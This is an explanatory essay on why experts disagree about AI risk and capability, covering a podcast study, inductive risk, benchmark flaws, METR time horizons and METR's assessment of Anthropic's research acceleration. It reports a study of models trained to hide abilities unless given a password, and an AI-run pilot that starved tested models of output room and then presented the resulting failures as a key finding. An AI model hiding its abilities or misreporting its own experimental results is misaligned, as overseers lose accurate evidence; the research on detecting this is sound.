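All the data come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests. The guests include economists, historians and entrepreneurs, and many are not technical experts on AI. The reasons they gave on air for their views may also differ from their real reasons.

AI models assigned the labels. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check covered only the arguments, but the percentages in the table also depend on how the models labelled the divergences and picked out the roots.

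The companionship figures are especially uncertain because they rest on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Across all divergences, not just root ones, evaluative divergences were 7.8 percentage points more common than the mix of premises would predict. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 points below the prediction to 20.6 points above it, so values may have no special role in that debate.

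The models may have missed values that guests never voiced. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered unstated premises, and that months of structured debate between opposing experts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also pointed to forecasts and causes as the source of disagreement. But a model that fills in a missing value will probably supply an uncontroversial one, such as that extinction is bad. Carmen and Dev, the two advisers who agreed on the chance of harm but weighed it differently, would both have said that, and would have disagreed only when asked how much delay they would accept to avoid the harm.

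Newman's claim is about policy, but the three debates are mostly about what AI will do. Koçak and colleagues also extracted 157 conclusions about regulation from the podcast, but did not compare them in pairs. Where a guest did turn to policy, values became more prominent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were causal, but the other two were about whether the change is desirable and whether harm to a minority calls for urgent action when people gain on average.

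### Does concern come from knowing more?

Some experts may disagree because they have never come across each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun puts it near zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

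The answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think catastrophic risks overstated and to want AGI sooner. The other saw it as an agent that might resist control, and tended to know more about safety research. One of the terms in the survey was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

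The correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show what causes what, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers learn these terms as part of their work. The sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship, but they rejected the claim that risks are overstated so much more firmly than the academics did (1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) that they could have produced much of the correlation themselves. Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

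Even a strong correlation would not show that the worried experts are right, since people who know the vocabulary of astrology are presumably also more likely to believe in it. A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation and attribute concern to a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. Because Field assigned the passages at random, this is a better test of whether sceptics only need to hear the arguments, and it gives that idea little support. However, participants read for only a few minutes, so the experiment does not rule out an effect from longer exposure.

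Respondents' beliefs about AI were also related to what they wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon agreed more that people can always switch AI off (3.4 out of 5) than those who never wanted it built (1.8). Newman would say that this belief leads people to want AGI, but wanting to build it could instead lead them to believe it is controllable.

### How much evidence is enough?

Sorting disagreements into facts and values assumes that we can tell them apart. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the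 chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Suppose two evaluators both see a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Let *q* be that chance, *M* the cost of clearing a dangerous model, and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *q* × *M*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *D*. So an evaluator should clear it if

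*q* × *M* < (1 − *q*) × *D*, which rearranges to *q* < *D*/(*D* + *M*).

If the first evaluator thinks clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, their threshold is 1/10, and they report that the model is safe. If the second thinks it is 99 times as bad, their threshold is 1/100, and they report that nobody has shown the model to be safe. The evaluators disagree only about how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model, though they sound as if they disagree about the model itself.

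One of Newman's own examples also mixes facts with values. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, because it rested on "almost entirely speculative risks". The blogger Scott Alexander compared such objections to opposing nuclear safety because no plant had ever melted down. Newman treats their disagreement as a factual one about whether a catastrophe would give any warning, but it also depends on whether passing an unnecessary law is worse than passing a necessary one too late.

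The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report that the chance is 5% and leave the decision to somebody else. Rudner had already considered this, and argued that reporting a 5% chance means accepting the hypothesis that the chance is 5%, so scientists must again decide whether the evidence is enough. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have never refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi. Levi held that values matter to decisions about how to act, and that scientists, as scientists, only have to decide what to believe. Jeffrey's advice works for the two evaluators, who would both report 5%.

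It works less well when the judgment comes before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on at least three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, in 1990, seven pathologists resorted to a vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, so regulators may allow too much of it, while calling every one cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, so industry may pay for needless controls. A regulator who receives only the final risk estimate cannot tell how the pathologist classified the borderline growths.

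AI testers also have to decide which way to err, for instance when a model gives a half-right answer about a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether tests for chemical and biological dangers overstate or understate the risk. Even choosing a test can require a value judgment. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes two tests that differ in how much they reveal. If the evidence is incomplete, someone must judge whether the difference matters enough to justify the more burdensome test.

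For Douglas, values only help to decide which mistake to guard against. They are not evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. A pathologist can therefore report how many slides were borderline and give the result with those slides counted each way, and an AI tester can do the same with half-right answers. This separates facts from values quite well when people notice they are making a judgment, but a large evaluation may involve hundreds of small judgments, and nobody will report every alternative.

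Koçak and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When the models produced a few labels outside the five types, the researchers classed disputes about whether evidence justifies belief or action as evaluative. They admit that their scheme has no separate category for such disputes.

### Fighting about values with science

People can also argue about science when they really disagree about values. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, points out that research on climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops has often increased controversy. He blames an "excess of objectivity", meaning that nature is so complicated that each side can find respectable facts to support its values. Further research gives both sides more facts to choose from.

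A scientist's discipline can affect the choice. In 2001 two researchers reported that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, a plant geneticist, called the paper worthless because of its laboratory methods. Allison Snow, an ecologist, agreed that half of it was weak, but she thought the other half was well supported and found the paper important for understanding how genes spread. Sarewitz thinks each discipline's standards go with its view of what matters, since plant geneticists want to improve particular crops and ecologists worry about effects on whole ecosystems.

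He contrasts these disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on how many votes each candidate had won in Florida. The answer was a whole number, but experts would still have had to decide which spoiled ballots to count, and an unofficial recount found that either man could have won, depending on which ballots were counted. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and people broadly accepted the new president without agreeing on the count.

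Sarewitz argues that environmental controversies exist only because people's values and interests conflict, so politicians should deal with that conflict openly before expecting science to help. Arguing through science also excludes people. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that often only credentialed experts can take part.

The podcast count doesn't show whether Newman or Sarewitz is right, because most of the disagreements would look technical even if people were hiding their values behind technical arguments. If experts came to agree about AI's future, Newman would expect much of the policy dispute to disappear, while Sarewitz would expect the parties to find other facts to argue about.

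The claim that controversy needs a conflict of values seems too strong for AI. Ada and Boris wanted the same things but gave opposite advice because they disagreed about the chance of harm. Forecasters such as Cotra have changed their predictions after seeing new test results, which would be odd if the predictions only expressed their values. An expert's discipline also seems to matter less than it did with maize, since computer scientists and economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave similar forecasts.

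Science has sometimes helped to end environmental disputes. The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sarewitz replies that this was an easier problem because it had one main cause. Diplomats were ready to cut the chemicals before scientists had answered the main questions, and the manufacturer DuPont had invented substitutes. If he is right, evidence about AI will do most to end a dispute when the companies concerned can afford to accept it.

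### From forecasts to identities

Koçak and colleagues warn that factual disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts over identity and values, which would be harder to resolve.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes two camps that already show signs of this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm AI companies were already causing. People often call the two sides AI safety and AI ethics, although both names are misleading.

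The split comes partly from a disagreement about facts. The safety camp generally thinks that developers will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while the ethics camp considers this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement also affects whether the two camps trust each other. People who think rogue AI is a fantasy may see those who keep warning about it as advertising the industry's products, and people who think it likely may see those who dismiss it as reckless. Once each side doubts the other's good faith, it has a reason to ignore the other's evidence as well.

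The camps also differ in values. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety camp as mainly utilitarian, seeking to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. The ethics camp gives priority to people who already bear most of the harm. Agreement about rogue AI would therefore resolve only part of the dispute.

It is unclear how far the hardening has gone. Koçak and colleagues pooled eight years of interviews and did not measure whether disputes had shifted from forecasts to values. Bristow and colleagues say that many people fit neither camp and that the two camps support many of the same policies. The views of Field's respondents also overlapped. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

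## Why do experts disagree about what existing systems can do?

Experts disagree even about AI models they can test. In November 2026, two experienced testers tried Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 and published very different verdicts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Eight days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and five other models had all fallen short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

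Mollick's and Epoch's conclusions are closer than they sound, because Mollick also found important areas where the model is well behind people. But Mollick asked the model to make the most impressive thing it could and judged the result himself, while Epoch gave the models jobs that its staff do and marked the work against a list of requirements.

To draw a conclusion about capability from results like these, a tester has to decide which tasks to use, how much help to give the model, how to mark its answers, and how often it has to succeed. The tester also has to check that the tasks were not in the model's training data and judge whether they resemble real work. Competent people can disagree about each of these decisions. A failure shows only that one attempt failed, and a success may not carry over to other tasks.

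### Tasks, help and marks

The choice of tasks can determine which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and criticised rival tests for choosing fields by share of the economy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their tasks but 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both rankings can be right, because a chip designer and a research group need different things from a model.

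Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges them into one scale, on which OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at first led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But when Jaeho Lee calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore disagree about which model is better.

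Testers also disagree about how much help a model should get. OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The model played through an adapter, software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio notes that this is arguably realistic if products such as ChatGPT normally do the same, but that OpenAI's chart compares the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. So although the score is good evidence of what Astra can do with the adapter, it is a poor measure of how much Astra improves on those models.

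The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, raises the same problem. Human judges compare each piece of AI work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. But the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working, so the rise reflects improvements in both the models and the scaffolding. (Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 gives a score of 41.3%.) People who think better scaffolding would have raised the early scores will say that 2.5% understated what those models could do, while people interested in what a customer could have got from them at the time may consider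 it about right.

The same work can look good or bad depending on how it is marked. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. A marker who gives partial credit would score its reports 90% on average, while one who requires all ten would pass only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰). The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several sources, which a hurried marker would probably miss too.

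### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, AI companies used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It has 500 problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. The model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

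By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the benchmark were at fault. It took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug but chose another name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that the problem didn't ask for.

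That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so 80.9% would be close to perfect. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from the software's release notes which version had introduced that setting.

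OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to test what three models from different companies could reproduce from the benchmark, with up to 15 turns of prompting per problem. All three had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced parts of the problem and its solution word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

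Broken tests understate what models can do and memorised answers overstate it, so experts could have cited OpenAI's findings to argue either that the 80.9% was too low or that it was too high.

One way to check for memorised answers is to test a model on something new. Epoch's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest difficulty and 35% at the sequel's. These results suggest that Astra was not relying on prior knowledge alone, but they don't show how much that knowledge helped, because the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier (top human players win about 95% of runs there, against 85% in the original).

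### How a time horizon depends on the success rate

An expert who says that a model can do a task has some success rate in mind, often without stating it. METR's time horizons make the rate explicit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and treated the time they took as each task's length. Models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

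P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·log2(h/t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, *h*/*t* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula gives 1/2. Each time the task's length halves, the logarithm rises by 1 and the odds of success are multiplied by exp(β).

To find the horizon at another success rate *P*, we solve for *t*:

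*t* = *h* / 2^(ln(*P*/(1 − *P*))/β)

Suppose *h* is 10 hours and β is 0.6. At an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (1.386) by 0.6 gives 2.31, and 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is 10 hours divided by 5, or about 2 hours. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and the same steps give a divisor of about 202 and a horizon of about 3 minutes. A shallower curve widens the gap.

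| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 13 seconds |

So one expert can say that a model does ten-hour tasks while another says it is reliable only on three-minute ones, and both have read the same curve correctly. Which figure matters depends on the use. A hacker who gets five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but a hospital that gets one attempt per patient needs the stricter figure.

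The 99% horizon is also much harder to measure. An accurate estimate requires the curve to have the right shape far from its middle and the tasks to be nearly flawless. If one short task in a hundred had a broken test like those in SWE-bench Verified, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

At the other end of the curve, METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks used for the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) released a larger set in January, but even that had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Cotra adds that METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for long tasks.

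The horizon is very uncertain because there are few long tasks. For two models with a β of 0.6 and horizons of 20 and 60 hours, the formula gives success rates of 69% and 85% on eight-hour tasks. With only ten such tasks, the first model would be expected to complete about seven and the second eight or nine, and luck could easily reverse their order. The published ranges are wide even for older models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4.

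In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's own researchers seem to share this worry. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

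Experts also disagree about how to interpret the time humans take on a task. A newcomer may need a day to fix a bug that the program's main author could fix in an hour, so a model that fixes it could be credited with a one-day task or a one-hour task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share a chart of software tasks as a sign that AI may soon replace much of human knowledge work, but it also quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

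### From benchmarks to Epoch's own work

Epoch tried to get closer to real work by testing models on tasks from its own work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research project design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

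Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

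The November round tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch's index, but Hong found that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two models with the same index score can differ on open-ended work because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks.

Such a gap also calls for caution because the set has only 11 tasks. A difference of 17 points on the average is a little less than full marks on two of them. Epoch's staff also marked the work by their own standards, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Models will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they learn to do, however much they improve.

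Experts may disagree about whether work that meets 82% of the requirements counts as a success. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of AI work from October if an employee had submitted it. But a flawed draft can still save time. If a report takes ten hours to write and an AI draft takes three hours to check and repair, using the AI saves seven hours. If the repairs take eleven hours because the experiment behind the draft was faulty, using the AI adds an hour. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers have to time people as they work.

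### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected software developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

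The result showed that these developers, who knew their projects very well, were slower when they used the tools of that time. It did not show that the models were bad at programming, but it did cast doubt on evidence that experts often rely on, their own impression that a tool helps.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks in total. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

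METR (2026) called these figures very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

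The missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Together they take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are probably too low. The follow-up did not overturn the earlier result, which was about older tools. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people nevertheless shared the 18% figure as if METR had established it.

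With the experiment in trouble, researchers have turned to weaker evidence. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that people typically estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions had been. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, a figure that outsiders cannot easily check. Assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, even though they know the same studies.

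### Apple's puzzles

A dispute from 2025 shows how experts can accept the same test results but disagree about whether the model or the test failed. That June, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, though they had room for more. Even giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had basic limits.

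Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. Lawsen meant it partly as a joke, and it contained its own mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that some larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, and Apple had counted the models' answers to them as failures. The other was that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. A stack of *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At roughly ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one correctly.

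The limit does not explain all the failures. The models were already failing at around ten discs, which need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. But completing that many moves also requires very high accuracy on each one. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 1,023 correctly only about 36% of the time.

In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. The failures Apple reported on the river puzzle were therefore due to a flaw in its test, but those on the Tower of Hanoi were at least partly due to limits in the models.

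The models are long out of date, and what they could do with eight discs no longer matters much. But more testing could settle only part of the argument, because the rest depends on what counts as reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning means following a procedure without slips would say the models failed, while someone who thinks it means finding the procedure would say they passed when they wrote the program.

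### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a more general form of this problem in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. This could mean that Weber had made a mistake or that the other detectors were not good enough. To judge which detectors were good, the physicists needed to know whether there were waves to find, but they disagreed about that too. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

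AI experts can reason in a circle, using their beliefs about a model to judge the tests that should inform those beliefs. Those who already believe a model can reason will suspect a test it fails and look for a bad prompt or a broken scoring rule. Those who doubt it will suspect a test it passes and look for memorised answers. Both suspicions are reasonable, since OpenAI found broken tests and memorised answers in the same benchmark. But experts who check only the results that contradict their beliefs will never have to change their minds.

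Collins thought that some experiments avoid this problem. He had also studied scientists building a new kind of laser, who all agreed that it worked if it could vaporise concrete. Some AI results are just as plain. If a model's attack code opens a locked test computer, or a proof-checking program accepts its proof, nobody needs a theory of machine reasoning to see that it succeeded. One success shows that the model can do the task, though not how often it would succeed.

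Experts can also show that a test is faulty without first agreeing about the model. Anyone can prove that a river puzzle has no solution, or see that a function's name appears in the tests but not in the instructions. The philosopher Allan Franklin argued similarly against Collins that physicists had good independent reasons for rejecting Weber's results. They had sent artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and Weber's method of analysis was worse at finding them.

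AI researchers can test elicitation methods in a similar way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could check whether elicitation found it without the password. Further training on a few good examples often revealed the ability, but not always. An evaluator whose methods find these deliberately hidden abilities has a stronger case for saying that a real model lacks an ability. But Weber answered his critics by arguing that real waves might not look like the artificial pulses, and a model's real abilities may likewise be harder to find than the ones researchers have hidden.

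## How much does unequal access to evidence explain?

Anyone can try most of the models that experts argue about in public, but AI companies also have stronger ones that only their staff and a few invited outsiders have seen. Some experts may disagree only because they have different evidence. If so, people inside a company should mostly agree with one another, and outsiders who see the same evidence should come to agree with them.

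Interests could also divide insiders from outsiders. A developer attracts investors if people believe its models are powerful, and it may avoid regulation if they believe the models are safe. Its investors have similar interests because they want their shares to rise. Safety groups can probably raise money more easily when donors are worried, and an academic known for doubting AI companies would be embarrassed if the companies turned out to be right. If interests explain the disagreement, people's conclusions should match their interests, and new evidence should do little to change them.

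People may also choose an employer because of what they already believe, which is a *selection effect*. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years has more reason to join a company building it than someone who expects it to improve office software slightly. If so, staff would have had the same expectations before they joined, and working with internal models would have changed those expectations very little.

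Anthropic's poll of its staff and the public cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests that none of them has a large effect, because people from the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as other experts. But few of the panel's first respondents worked at leading labs, where they could have seen the strongest models.

A better test would be to show outsiders a company's private evidence and see whether they change their minds. Something close to this happened at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

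### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

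Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, as well as its own analyses of how much AI speeds up work and its forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely heavily on the company's own measurements (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

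METR's main published estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

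Researchers look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to the scores from a later period. The speed-up is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9.

That is METR's actual estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

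Private evidence affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

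Selection does not explain METR's finding very well. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the assessment did not simply confirm what they already believed.

### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve. One threshold concerns AI research that is accelerated by AI. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. The measures planned for that point include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems.

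Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

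Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

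In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

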